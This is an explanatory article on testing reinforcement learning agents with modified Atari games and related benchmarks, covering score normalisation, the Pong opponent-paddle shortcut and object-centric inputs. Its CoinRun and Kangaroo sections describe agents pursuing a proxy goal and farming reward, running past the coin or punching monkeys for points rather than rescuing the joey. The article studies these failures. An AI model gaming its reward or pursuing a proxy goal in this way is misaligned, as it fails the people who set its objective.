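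In Freeway, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars. Setting them all to 0 turns every car black, which is a visual change. The same method can change the rules. Bytes 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and setting them all to one number makes the cars travel side by side at the same speed.

The right byte to change isn't always obvious. Pong stores the height of the computer's paddle in bytes 21 and 50, but only writing to byte 21 moves the paddle. The game never uses a new value written to byte 50 and replaces it at the next step.

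The variant called Lazy Enemy, which exposes the Pong shortcut, uses byte 21. The computer plays on the left and the agent on the right. At each step, the HackAtari code compares the ball's horizontal position with its previous one. If the ball has moved to the right, it is heading for the agent, and the code resets the computer's paddle to the height it had when it hit the ball. This undoes any move the original program makes. When the agent returns the ball, the ball starts moving left, the overwriting stops, and the computer's paddle follows the ball as usual. An agent can therefore no longer infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle when it has to position its own, but a player who watches the ball is unaffected.

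Other variants need an edit only at the start of an episode, such as loading a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man. HackAtari can also replace the reward with a new formula, and Delfosse and colleagues had a language model write some of these formulas. The 2024 release contained 50 variants of 16 games, and the 2025 release contained more than 224 variants of 33 games.

HackAtari can only change what is in the game's working memory. In Kangaroo, for example, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey while monkeys throw coconuts at her. HackAtari can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders, because their positions are fixed and never enter the working memory. For the same reason, many HackAtari variants take something out of a game or hold it still.

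### Rebuilding the games in source code

For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote 45 Atari games by hand in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. Movement, collisions and scoring are ordinary code that a researcher can edit.

A rewritten game may differ from the original in ways that matter. To look for differences, the researchers had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and another compare those rules with the new code. People then checked the results and played both versions side by side. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes, and can reverse a floe's direction at the cost of one igloo block. The second model flagged code that waived this cost once the igloo was complete. The manuals did not mention this exception, but the original game has it too.

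The copies differ slightly from the originals in timing and random numbers. Delfosse and colleagues note that these differences are enough to prevent a policy trained on one version from being used directly on the other, so they compared how agents learn in each. PPO agents trained from pixels had similar learning curves in both versions and reached scores of the same order of magnitude. The agents also found the same shortcuts, for instance in Kangaroo.

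Researchers can change a JAXtari game with an internal modification, which replaces part of the code before the game is built, or a post-step modification, which changes the game's state after each step, much as HackAtari does. For example, to disable the monkeys in Kangaroo, a researcher can replace the function that controls them with one that does nothing, or let the function run and delete the monkeys after every step. The internal version runs faster because it becomes part of the compiled game.

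Of the 45 games, 23 came with ready-made modifications. Some examples:

| Kind of change | Game | Modification |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Freeway | Bicycles replace the cars |
| Visual | Pong | The player's paddle turns red |
| Layout | Kangaroo | The ladders swap sides |
| Dynamics | Breakout | The ball drifts to the right |
| Dynamics | Gravitar | Gravity pushes the ship away instead of pulling it in |
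| Reward | Beam Rider | Shooting costs points |

HackAtari cannot move the ladders. Delfosse and colleagues also list altered rewards as one of JAXtari's additions, although HackAtari could already change rewards from outside the game.

Some modifications change both how a game looks and how it works. One replaces Kangaroo's coconuts with fireballs of a different width and height. The new picture alone would be a visual change, but a larger projectile is harder to dodge, so an agent that fails might have misread the fireball or left too little room to avoid it.

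### What happened to agents in the 15 test games

JAXtari can run thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. On a single A100, a data-centre GPU, a PPO agent took an average of 32 minutes to train for 100 million steps from pixels, and 8 minutes from a list of object properties. At four frames per step, 100 million steps is twice as much play as Blüml and colleagues gave their agents. This speed makes it practical to train a new agent for every variant and to repeat the whole experiment.

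To test robustness, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games for 10 million steps, with three training runs per game. They then had each agent play the modified versions without further training, ten times per run. The agents did worse in most of the modified games, including some that were simpler than the originals, and rarely improved. In several games, changing how the objects were drawn, without changing the gameplay, was enough to make the agents do worse.

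The overall result pools visual changes, new rules, simplifications and harder variants, so it doesn't show which kind reduced performance most. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting these categories separately, since some modifications change the objective or the best strategy. In the Beam Rider variant, for example, an agent trained to shoot will keep shooting and lose points, however well it learned the original game.

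The agents may also have been more fragile because JAXtari never repeated an action at random in this test, whereas the emulator used by Blüml and colleagues did. Each game began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, but a policy whose timing is never disturbed mid-game has less need to learn to recover.

### Game modes and adjustable physics

Some Atari cartridges let players change the rules by choosing a game mode or flipping a difficulty switch, and the standard emulator gives researchers access to both. In Breakout, the harder setting shrinks the paddle. Space Invaders has modes with moving shields and others with invisible invaders.

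These variants have an advantage over HackAtari's because the games' original designers, not researchers, created them. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained agents in the default modes of four games and found that they transferred poorly to other modes of the same game. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu and colleagues, 2022) treats the modes as combinations of separate design factors. It reports some zero-shot transfer, but the amount depended heavily on which factors occurred together, so the effects of moving shields and faster bombs, for example, cannot simply be added up.

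The drawback is that researchers have to use the modes as they are. Invisible invaders change only the picture and moving shields change the dynamics, but a single mode may combine several such features. Many games have few modes or none. JAXtari omits the original modes and uses its own modifications instead.

Simulated control tasks allow finer adjustments than HackAtari, where the monkeys are either present or absent. CARL, a benchmark from 2021, takes familiar tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and makes physical quantities like gravity, mass and pole length adjustable. A researcher can raise gravity by 5 per cent, then 10, then 20, and see where the agent starts to fail. CARL can also include these quantities in the agent's observation or leave them out, so a researcher can test the same change in gravity as a visible or a hidden rule change and measure how much the agent gains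 from having that information.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 60 tasks and can disturb the observations, actions, rewards or dynamics. Some of these disturbances resemble faulty equipment more than changed rules. With a noisy sensor, for example, the robot and the floor behave as before, but the agent's readings are slightly wrong. This changes the observation function, even though no images are involved.

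### Monopoly with new rules

In all of these tests, an agent's developers can look up the variants beforehand. GNOME, a platform for altered board games, avoids this by having one team build the agents and another choose the changes. It was developed for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how it works with Monopoly.

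A change of colour can change how a game works. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of one colour before building houses on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are both blue. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, the owner of either property can build on it at once, because each is now the only one of its colour. If both turn lime green, the game plays as before. The program's description of the board differs from the usual one in both cases, but only the first requires a new strategy.

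Another change is to add dice. Connecticut Avenue is three squares beyond Oriental Avenue, in the same colour group. With two dice, a player on Oriental has a 2 in 36 chance of rolling a three and paying rent to the same owner twice in a row. With three dice the chance is 1 in 216, and with four it is zero. Colour groups therefore earn less, and owning all four railroads, which are spread around the board, becomes relatively more attractive. An agent could work this out from the number of dice, before losing any money.

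GNOME measures adaptation, because agents keep playing after the change and can use what they observe. They are not allowed to go offline to retrain or study many examples before continuing. Two of the first three teams to take part used methods such as probabilistic reasoning and planning instead of reinforcement learning. Agents receive the state of the board as data, so GNOME does not test whether they can interpret images.

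### Turning scores into a measure of robustness

A Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. In HackAtari's first experiments, PPO agents averaged 16.0 on the original game and −12.6 against the Lazy Enemy. The agents clearly did worse against the Lazy Enemy, but the ratio of the two scores is meaningless, and a drop of 28.6 points in Pong can't be compared with a drop of 500 in Ms. Pac-Man. Researchers therefore use several measures to put games on a common scale.

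The oldest is the human-normalised score:

(S − R) / (H − R),

where S is the agent's score, R is the score of a player who presses buttons at random, and H is a person's score. A random player gets 0 and the person gets 1.

A game-normalised score uses performance on the original game as the yardstick instead. Definitions vary, but a simple one is

(S_mod − R_mod) / (S_org − R_org),

where "mod" stands for the modified game and "org" for the original. The performance change, which JAXtari reports, expresses the same comparison as a gain or loss:

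[(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|.

Zero means no change. At −100 per cent, the agent is no better than a random player, and the result can go lower. The denominator is an absolute value, so an agent that began below random and improved gets a positive result.

A random player scores −20.7 on the original Pong, according to DeepMind's 2015 study of DQN. Against the Lazy Enemy, a random player scores −20.1. The people in the HackAtari experiment scored −13.7 on the original and −12.2 against the Lazy Enemy.

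| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-normalised, original | 36.7 / 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Human-normalised, Lazy Enemy | 7.5 / 7.9 | 0.95 |
| Game-normalised | 7.5 / 36.7 | 0.20 |
| Performance change | (7.5 − 36.7) / 36.7 | −80% |

In the second row, the agent copes with the Lazy Enemy about as well as the people tested, but those people were bad at Pong. DeepMind's professional games tester scored 9.3 on the original game, and measured against that standard, the agent's 5.2 becomes 1.2.

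The random baseline can matter just as much. In one variant of Boxing, the player can punch with only one arm. A random player roughly breaks even in the original but loses by 10.8 points in the variant. PPO agents' scores fell from 90.9 to 1.9, a performance change of −86 per cent when each version is measured against its own random baseline. Reusing the original baseline for the variant would give −98 per cent, which looks like a complete collapse in performance.

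When an agent is already good, its performance change can also be far more negative than positive. In Pong, an agent that starts at 16.0 can gain at most 12 per cent, by winning every game 21–0, but can lose just over 100 per cent. The people who started at −13.7 could gain up to 487 per cent. A difference in average change between agents and people therefore partly reflects how much room each had to improve.

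The problem becomes extreme when the original score is close to random. An agent that beats the random player by 2 points in the original game and by 8 in the modified one has improved by 300 per cent, possibly through luck. The performance change is undefined if the original difference is zero, as it often is in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may never find its first reward. JAXtari summarises its results with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. For changes of −100, −40, −10 and +900 per cent, the ordinary mean is +188 per cent and the interquartile mean is −25 per cent. The interquartile mean better describes the typical game, but it leaves out the −100 per cent collapse as well as the unusual +900 per cent gain.

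There is no formula for determining whether a variant is harder than the original game. People also did worse in one-armed Boxing, so some of the agents' drop in score might be unavoidable. Training new agents on the variant is one way to check. New PPO agents scored 82.2 in one-armed Boxing, so a PPO agent can box well with one arm, and most of the drop came from reusing the policy learned on the original game.

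That check fails if the change removes the rewards that agents learn from. PPO agents scored 1,838 on ordinary Kangaroo and 0 once the monkeys and falling coconuts were gone. Agents trained on this version from the start also scored 0, even though it is easier to play. People scored 12,200 on it, about five times their score on the original. Punching monkeys earns points in Kangaroo, so without monkeys an agent has to climb a long way before it earns anything, which makes the game harder to learn by trial and error.

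## Pixel agents and people on simplified games

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on simplifications, which are variants of a game that should be no harder for a person who can play the original. A lower score on a harder variant is little evidence of what an agent has learned, because most people and programs would lose more points if, for example, the computer's paddle in Pong moved twice as fast.

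### What an easier game can reveal

A simplification is most informative when it is also a compatible change, meaning that some policy π⁺ plays the original well and satisfies

J(π⁺; P′, r′) ≥ J(π⁺; P, r),

where P′ and r′ are the new dynamics and rewards. In Pong, for example, "move to where the ball will arrive" still works if the opponent stands still after each shot. If an agent matched π⁺ in training but scores far less on the variant, greater difficulty can't explain it, and the agent must have relied on a detail that has since changed.

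For many variants, nobody can describe π⁺ in a sentence, so researchers need other evidence that it exists, such as human performance. If people who have learned the original game do as well or better on the variant, the variant is probably not harder. But this evidence is indirect, because a person who sees that the traffic in Freeway has stopped can change plans immediately, while an agent in a zero-shot test keeps the policy it learned in training. People could therefore do well on a variant where the old behaviour no longer works, if the new behaviour is easy to find.

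A variant can also be easier to play but offer fewer points. A player who used to punch monkeys in Kangaroo may score less once the monkeys are removed, even if the player is just as skilled as before.

### Six algorithms on 17 games

Blüml and colleagues trained pixel agents with DQN, three of its descendants (M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. The descendants change how DQN learns to estimate future rewards. C51, for instance, predicts a distribution of possible rewards rather than only the average. The agents trained on 17 unmodified Atari games for 200 million frames each and then played HackAtari variants without further training.

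In Pong, the PPO agents' average score fell from 18 to −15 against the Lazy Enemy, the opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball. Agents that had won by about 21 points to 3 lost by about 21 to 6. The performance change, calculated with the random-player baselines given earlier for the two versions, is −87 per cent. HackAtari's first experiments had found a similar fall, so the result does not depend on one set of training runs.

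The fall was even larger in Kangaroo. An agent that averaged 13,525 points on the original game scored 0 without the monkeys and coconuts. In one of Blüml and colleagues' main examples, agents also failed to cross the road in Freeway when the cars stood still.

Blüml and colleagues summarise the losses on a poster that shows the average fall in human-normalised score, where 1 is the gap between a random player and a person:

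| Algorithm | Average fall in human-normalised score |
|---|---|
| M-DQN | 1.4 |
| C51 | 1.4 |
| DQN | 1.3 |
| PPO | 1.2 |
| i-DQN | 1.0 |
| IMPALA | 0.5 |

The performance of five of the six algorithms fell by at least the gap between a person and a player pressing buttons at random. These algorithms learn in quite different ways, so a quirk of any one of them is unlikely to be the cause. They do share the game, the reward and the screen image.

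IMPALA lost much less, perhaps because of its training system or its usually deeper network. The absolute fall in score also depends on where an agent starts, since one that starts at twice the human level can fall further than one that starts at the human level. Even so, IMPALA's result suggests that learning from pixels does not by itself determine the size of the losses.

In some variants of StarGunner, a space shooting game, agents scored higher than on the original. A frozen policy can benefit from a change that suits its existing behavior. For example, an agent that flies about and fires constantly will hit more targets if they become easier to hit, even if it doesn't detect the change. Improvement on a simplified game is therefore weak evidence of understanding. The higher scores do show that altering a game's memory isn't enough by itself to make an agent fail.

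The poster separates strict simplifications from variants that should leave the difficulty unchanged, such as a new colour scheme. Much the same reasoning applies to both, since a person who can play the original should score at least as well on either. But an agent that fails because a car is black has misread the picture, while one that fails because a car is standing still may have read it correctly.

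### How people did on the same variants

Blüml and colleagues tested people on 15 of the games. People did better on most of the variants than on the original games, including some variants where the agents' performance dropped sharply. They did worse on the Ms. Pac-Man variant and slightly worse on the Bank Heist one.

The paper's main text gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, so the analysis most likely included 128 people.

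Everyone played the original game before its variant, which is the right order for testing whether a skill carries over. But people had more practice by the time they reached the variant, so some of their improvement may have come from practice alone. A control group that played the original twice would have shown how much. If that group's scores had risen by 20 per cent, for example, practice would account for most of a 25 per cent rise on a variant.

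Practice could explain the small gains in people's scores. Where scores only held steady, the variant may have been slightly harder, with practice making up the difference. Practice is a much less plausible explanation for the results in Kangaroo, where people in the HackAtari experiments scored about five times as much without the monkeys.

If people do worse on the Ms. Pac-Man variant despite the extra practice, it is probably harder than the original and should not count as a simplification. An agent's loss there could then be partly due to the added difficulty. People's slight loss in Bank Heist is harder to interpret, because a small difference between sessions could be chance.

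People also have a lifetime of experience outside the games. They know that stationary cars don't run anyone over, whereas an agent has only seen ten lanes of moving rectangles. The study shows that the variants are easy for someone with that background, but not that 200 million frames of the original game contain enough information for an agent to learn the same thing.

### The Pong shortcut, step by step

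In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered the Pong shortcut while examining agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of objects, calculate relations such as the distance between two of them, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In one Pong position, the tests that led to the chosen move compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

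The opponent's paddle follows the ball with only a small delay, even after hitting it back. Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of more than 0.99 between the heights of the paddle and the ball, so a straight-line prediction of one height from the other would leave less than 2 per cent of the variance unexplained.

A simple model shows why training doesn't correct this. Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose that the agent aims its own paddle at

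w·b + (1 − w)·e,

where w is the weight it gives to the ball. The agent misses the ball's height by (1 − w)·(e − b). In ordinary play, e and b differ by only a few pixels, so an agent with w = 0.1 returns the ball about as reliably as one with w = 0.9. Their rewards are almost equal, and training has little reason to prefer one over the other. The opponent's paddle may even be the better cue, because the game draws the ball with a flicker, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the agents' choice.

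Suppose the Lazy Enemy freezes its paddle and the ball travels to a height 60 pixels from it. The agent with w = 0.9 is off by 6 pixels and still returns the ball, since its own paddle is about 16 pixels tall. The agent with w = 0.1 is off by 54 pixels and misses. The ball is on the screen for both agents and moves by the same physics as before.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested a visual change in which the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. The convolutional pixel agents and the decision-tree agents both fell to about the level of a random player, and different versions of DQN gave similar results.

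They then removed the opponent from the list of objects, so the decision-tree agents had to learn without it. These agents played well in both the ordinary game and the invisible-opponent version. Success in the first guaranteed success in the second, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same input in both. The more useful finding is that the agents learned to play well without knowing where the opponent was. They could win by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

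### Agents that run past the coin

In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the player starts at the left of a level and crosses obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) reports an experiment in which PPO agents trained on the usual levels and then played levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. This changes the layout but not the dynamics or the reward.

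The agents generally ignored the coin. They jumped over obstacles, avoided enemies and ran to the end of the level, picking up the coin only if they happened to run into it. During training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had required the same moves, and the agents had learned to reach the end.

jbkjr and Langosco distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck. Here the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what the reward was for. They call this a failure of objective robustness, and the more common name is now goal misgeneralisation. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues apply that name to shortcut learning in reinforcement learning generally. The narrower use is more informative, because an agent that runs skilfully to the wrong place presents a different problem from one that misses the ball.

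Another set of agents trained on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. The more often it moved, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. A reader pointed out in the comments that random placement in just 2 per cent of training was enough to cut these failures to about a third. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers changed only the link between the coin and the end of the level, and the agents' behaviour changed as predicted. The extra variety also made failures of capability somewhat more common.

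In one of two related maze experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and they almost always chose the star. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was a mistake.

In the other, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With eight keys and four chests, an agent needs only four keys, but the trained agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Unlike the moved coin, this case involves no misleading position or colour. The agents had learned to pursue keys as a means to the reward, and they kept doing so when extra keys were no longer useful.

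### Why importance maps missed the problem

The importance maps that highlighted the ball and both paddles in Pong failed to reveal the shortcut because such maps show how much each part of the image influences the network's output, not what information the network takes from that part. Some measure how much the output changes when part of the image changes slightly, and others trace the output back through the network's layers. In the model above, an agent with w = 0.1 uses both the ball and the opponent's paddle, so a map can highlight both. A real agent might also use the ball's horizontal position to time its move while taking the height from the opponent's paddle. The ball would then be important, but not for the reason a person looking at the map would assume.

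CoinRun provides a second example. An earlier analysis of an agent trained on ordinary levels found that the network seemed to assign positive value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with a moved coin, the network generally no longer did so. In one playthrough, the agent's estimate of its future reward rose far more as it neared the right-hand wall than in response to the coin. Jacob Hilton pointed out in the comments that the analysed agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, whereas the levels with a moved coin were based on the Procgen version, which lacks the original's grey squares in the top left corner. That mismatch may explain some of the difference between the maps. The agents' behaviour in the main experiment is much clearer evidence than the maps.

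Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept that a map alone can't establish whether a policy uses a highlighted feature. They total each object's importance over many images, track the totals through training, and combine them with behavioural tests, such as changing the brick colour in Breakout. They also cite a 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7 per cent of the claims they based on such maps.

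Another way to check a map is to hide everything outside the highlighted area. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained a network to select the parts of an Atari screen from which a second network could predict the player's next action. The maps for human players covered less of the screen than the matching maps for M-DQN agents. This fits the idea that people depend on fewer cues, although the maps show what is enough to predict an action, which may not be what caused it.

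The distinction is important in Pong because the opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball. If a player watched only the ball, a network shown only the opponent's paddle could still predict the player's moves quite well. A map that highlights the wrong object would then pass the masking test.

### Other explanations for a collapse

Difficulty can't explain why an agent's performance collapses on a simplified game, but several other causes are possible. The network may be processing an unfamiliar input incorrectly, the policy may never have learned what to do without a threat, or the rewards may have favoured a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

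In Pong, the invisible-opponent test cannot show whether the agent fails because it relies on a shortcut or because the picture is unfamiliar. A screen with only one paddle never occurs in training, so the network might have failed even if it had relied mainly on the ball. The Lazy Enemy is better evidence, because the ball and both paddles look the same as in training and only their relative positions are new. Together with the decision tree and the measured correlation, it makes the shortcut the most likely explanation. But the decision tree comes from a different kind of agent, so the evidence for pixel agents remains indirect. Placing the opponent's paddle at a series of false heights and checking whether the agent's paddle follows could strengthen it.

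The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal because the coin was always at the end of the level in training. Unfamiliar input is a poor explanation, since agents that couldn't read the screen would have fallen into pits and collided with enemies, and these agents crossed the levels competently. The reward didn't cause the error either, because it came only from the coin.

Kangaroo is the clearest case of rewards favouring a goal other than the intended one, because punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing up to rescue the joey. In the experiments with readable agents, convolutional agents reached fairly high scores without completing the level. When Delfosse and colleagues gave the decision-tree agents an extra reward for getting closer to the joey, they completed it every time. Delfosse and colleagues also found that agents exploit the same shortcuts in the rebuilt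 JAXtari versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist, so a quirk of the original program is unlikely to explain the behaviour.

An agent that punches monkeys is doing what its reward encouraged. Its score of 0 when the monkeys are removed shows that it never learned to rescue the joey, but it isn't evidence that the agent misunderstood the game it was trained on. The absence of threats may also contribute, because an agent that has only ever moved in response to monkeys and coconuts has no practice at moving without them. The score alone isn't enough to tell these two causes apart.

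Freeway is harder to explain. Its reward is for crossing the road, which a person would also see as the goal, so a misleading reward is unlikely to be the cause. The agent may be waiting for a stopped car to pass. Or the network might be responding almost arbitrarily to an unfamiliar input, since in training the cars had always moved between the agent's four stacked images, and now every car is in the same place in all four.

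Stopping the cars in one lane at a time would help separate these explanations. An agent that has learned to wait should cross the moving lanes normally and get stuck only behind a parked car in its path. If a parked car in a distant lane also disrupts the agent's movements, the unfamiliar picture is the more likely cause.

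## How object-centric inputs are made and what they leave out

A pixel agent has to find the cars, monkeys and balls in the image itself, whereas an agent with an object-centric input receives them already located. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml and colleagues compared five such inputs with the ordinary screen image. They trained all the agents with PPO on unmodified games for 40 million frames, so the agents differed mainly in their inputs.

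### One Pong frame, five inputs

A frame of Pong shows an orange paddle on the left, a green one on the right, a white ball, and the score, all on a brown field. In the small grey image that a pixel agent receives, each paddle shrinks from 16 pixels tall to about 6, and the ball covers only a pixel or two.

*Object masks* keep the grey image inside a box around each object and turn everything outside the boxes black. The agent still receives each object's shape and shade. If an object doesn't fill its box, a little background remains around it.

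*Binary masks* show every box as solid white, so the agent can tell an object's position and size but not what it is. This matters little in Pong, because the ball is much smaller than a paddle and each paddle stays on its own side. It could matter more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the ghosts change colour when they become safe to eat.

*Class masks* fill each box with a shade that stands for the object's type. The player's paddle gets one shade, the opponent's another and the ball a third, whatever their colours on the screen. Where two boxes overlap, one hides part of the other.

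*Planes* avoid the overlap by giving each type its own black-and-white image, much as some chess programs use one image per kind of piece. The input grows with the number of types. Pong has three, so a stack of four frames becomes 12 images, or 84,672 values, three times as many as a pixel agent receives. Training took 6 to 10 hours per run with planes, compared with 2 to 4 hours for the other image inputs.

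The *semantic vector* replaces the image with a list of numbers. In OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode*, each object's attributes include a category, a position, a width and a height. With four numbers per object for position and size, and two frames instead of four, the vector for Pong's three objects has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 numbers.

| Input | Colour | Shape | Type | Spatial layout | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
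| Object masks | As a shade of grey | Yes | Only through appearance | Yes | Only inside the boxes |
| Binary masks | No | Box size only | No | Yes | No |
| Class masks | No | Box size only | As a shade | Yes | No |
| Planes | No | Box size only | As a separate image | Yes | No |
| Semantic vector | Only if listed as an attribute | Box size only | By place in the list | As coordinates | No |

The vector contains the positions, but the network has to learn how they relate. For example, to detect whether the ball is level with the paddle, it must in effect subtract one coordinate from another. In an image, a small filter that covers both objects can respond to the pattern directly, wherever it occurs on the screen.

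"Background" here means everything the detector does not treat as an object, and some of it matters to the game. *OCAtari* does not extract mazes, so all five inputs leave out the walls in Ms. Pac-Man, except for any fragments inside the boxes of an object mask.

### Where the objects come from

OCAtari can find objects by reading their positions from the console's memory or by searching the screen for known colours in expected places. The choice matters when researchers recolour an object. Turning a boxer red does not change the bytes that store his position, but a search for his old colour would no longer find him.

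The 2025 paper says only that the objects came from OCAtari. An earlier short paper by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, allows either method. The experiments most likely read the objects from memory, which is the default in OCAtari's documentation. The example in the paper's official code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms lists as *ocatariwrappers*, keeps that default. In OCAtari's source code, the option that returns a list of objects works only with memory. The study of simplified games, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, reuses these agents and describes their masks as "learned visual decompositions", but the example code uses no learned detector.

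Detection from memory is close to perfect, so the experiments show what a policy can do when it does not have to detect objects itself. An agent that has to detect them in an image would make more detection errors. If a detector missed the ball in one frame out of twenty, independently each time, about 19 per cent of four-frame stacks would be missing the ball in at least one frame.

Memory can also contain more than the screen shows. *OCAtari* notes that memory extraction still returns flickering objects in frames where they are invisible. In those frames, a binary mask would show a white box where the screen is empty. An object mask copies the screen, so its box would contain no object. Part of any advantage that binary masks, class masks, planes and vectors have over pixels may therefore come from this extra information.

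### Learning to find objects in an image

Most environments have no convenient map of their memory, and a robot has only its sensors. One alternative is slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It represents an image as a fixed set of vectors, called slots, and training encourages each slot to describe one object.

A network first turns the image into a grid of features. Each slot k then gets a score m_ik for how well it matches the features at location i, and the slots compete for that location:

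a_ik = exp(m_ik) / Σ_j exp(m_ij).

The shares a_ik at each location add up to 1. If three slots score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79 per cent of the location and the others about 11 per cent each. The model then updates each slot from an average of the features, weighted by that slot's shares, and repeats the process for a few rounds. Finally, a second network redraws the image from the slots, and training reduces the difference between the redrawn image and the original, which doesn't require anyone to label objects.

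This training signal works better for large objects than for small ones. The ball in Pong covers about 8 of the screen's 33,600 pixels, so a network that leaves it out of the redrawn image makes almost no error, even though the game depends on the ball. *OCAtari* tested two other learned extractors, SPACE and SPOC, and found them less reliable than its own extraction. Some methods for video also assume that objects move and do not vanish between frames.

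The number of slots is fixed in advance, as Wei, Nejjar and Fink (2026) note in *Rethinking Object-Centric Representations for Video Dynamics Modeling*, while the number of objects in a scene can change. Mun, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *3D-Aware Disentangled Representation for Compositional Reinforcement Learning* that object-centric representations in general also have trouble when one object hides another or when an image leaves the scene's depth ambiguous.

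In prompted segmentation, a person supplies words such as "robot arm" or "cube", and an already trained model outlines the matching parts of the image. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2026) turns these segments into tokens, which are vectors that each describe one object. The number of tokens can change from one step to the next, and the method does not need to reconstruct the image.

*Objects matter* (2025) points out that a text prompt may not be enough to identify an object in all its states. For example, a model prompted with "ghost" might find the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man before they turn blue but not afterwards. *Objects matter* instead uses Cutie, a segmentation model that tracks objects through a video from a few annotated frames. Cutie worked on Atari games and on Hollow Knight, a more recent and visually richer game, without training on images from either.

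All these methods detect objects from the image, so a visual change can disrupt the detection. Experiments that read objects from memory do not test for this.

### Earlier object channels

Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) had already used the idea behind planes in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added "object channels" to the colour image, one for each type of object, with a 1 at every pixel that belongs to such an object and a 0 elsewhere. To find the objects, they made small template pictures by hand, slid each one across the screen and measured how closely it matched at every position. They tested several algorithms on five Atari games and reported improvements of 1 to 20 per cent over existing methods. The agents still received the full image, so adding the channels did not remove any information.

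Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also tried removing the image. They used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and the game Frostbite, where colour and screen position are enough to identify every type of object. Their software made eight masks per frame, for things such as the player, the ice floes and the igloo. They trained ten agents per input for ten million steps, equivalent to about a week of continuous play:

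| Input | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 9,748 | 1,652 |
| Pixels and eight masks | 14,277 | 1,282 |
| Eight masks only | 14,698 | 2,038 |
| Pixels and one mask for all moving objects | 13,169 | 1,209 |

The agents did as well without the image as with it. Davidson and Lake also conclude that separating the types helps, but the final gap between eight masks and one is smaller than the standard errors. After one day's worth of play, agents with eight masks did no better than pixel agents, so the masks did not speed up early learning.

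Davidson and Lake then tested the trained agents with one mask blanked out at a time. Without the mask for the player, the land, the floes or the igloo, scores collapsed, even for agents that could still see the full image. Those agents depended on the masks and had not learned to use the pixels as a backup. But hiding the edible fish raised the median score of agents that received only masks. Davidson and Lake suggest that the fish had drawn the agents away from finishing levels, which brings more points in the long run.

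Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) returned to the combined design in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* and report that agents with both object channels and pixels learn from less experience than agents with pixels alone.

### Scores on the original games

Removing most of the picture rarely hurt the agents in the 2025 experiments. The table shows interquartile means from three training runs per input, with ten test games per run:

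| Game | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 520 | 449 | 526 | 199 |
| Bank Heist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,330 | 1,300 | 1,274 | – |
| Bowling | 67 | 66 | 63 | 69 | 63 | 62 |
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 360 | 271 | 380 | 49 |
| Freeway | 32 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 30 |
| Frostbite | 47 | 47 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 63 |
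| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 906 | 912 | 802 | 988 | 378 |

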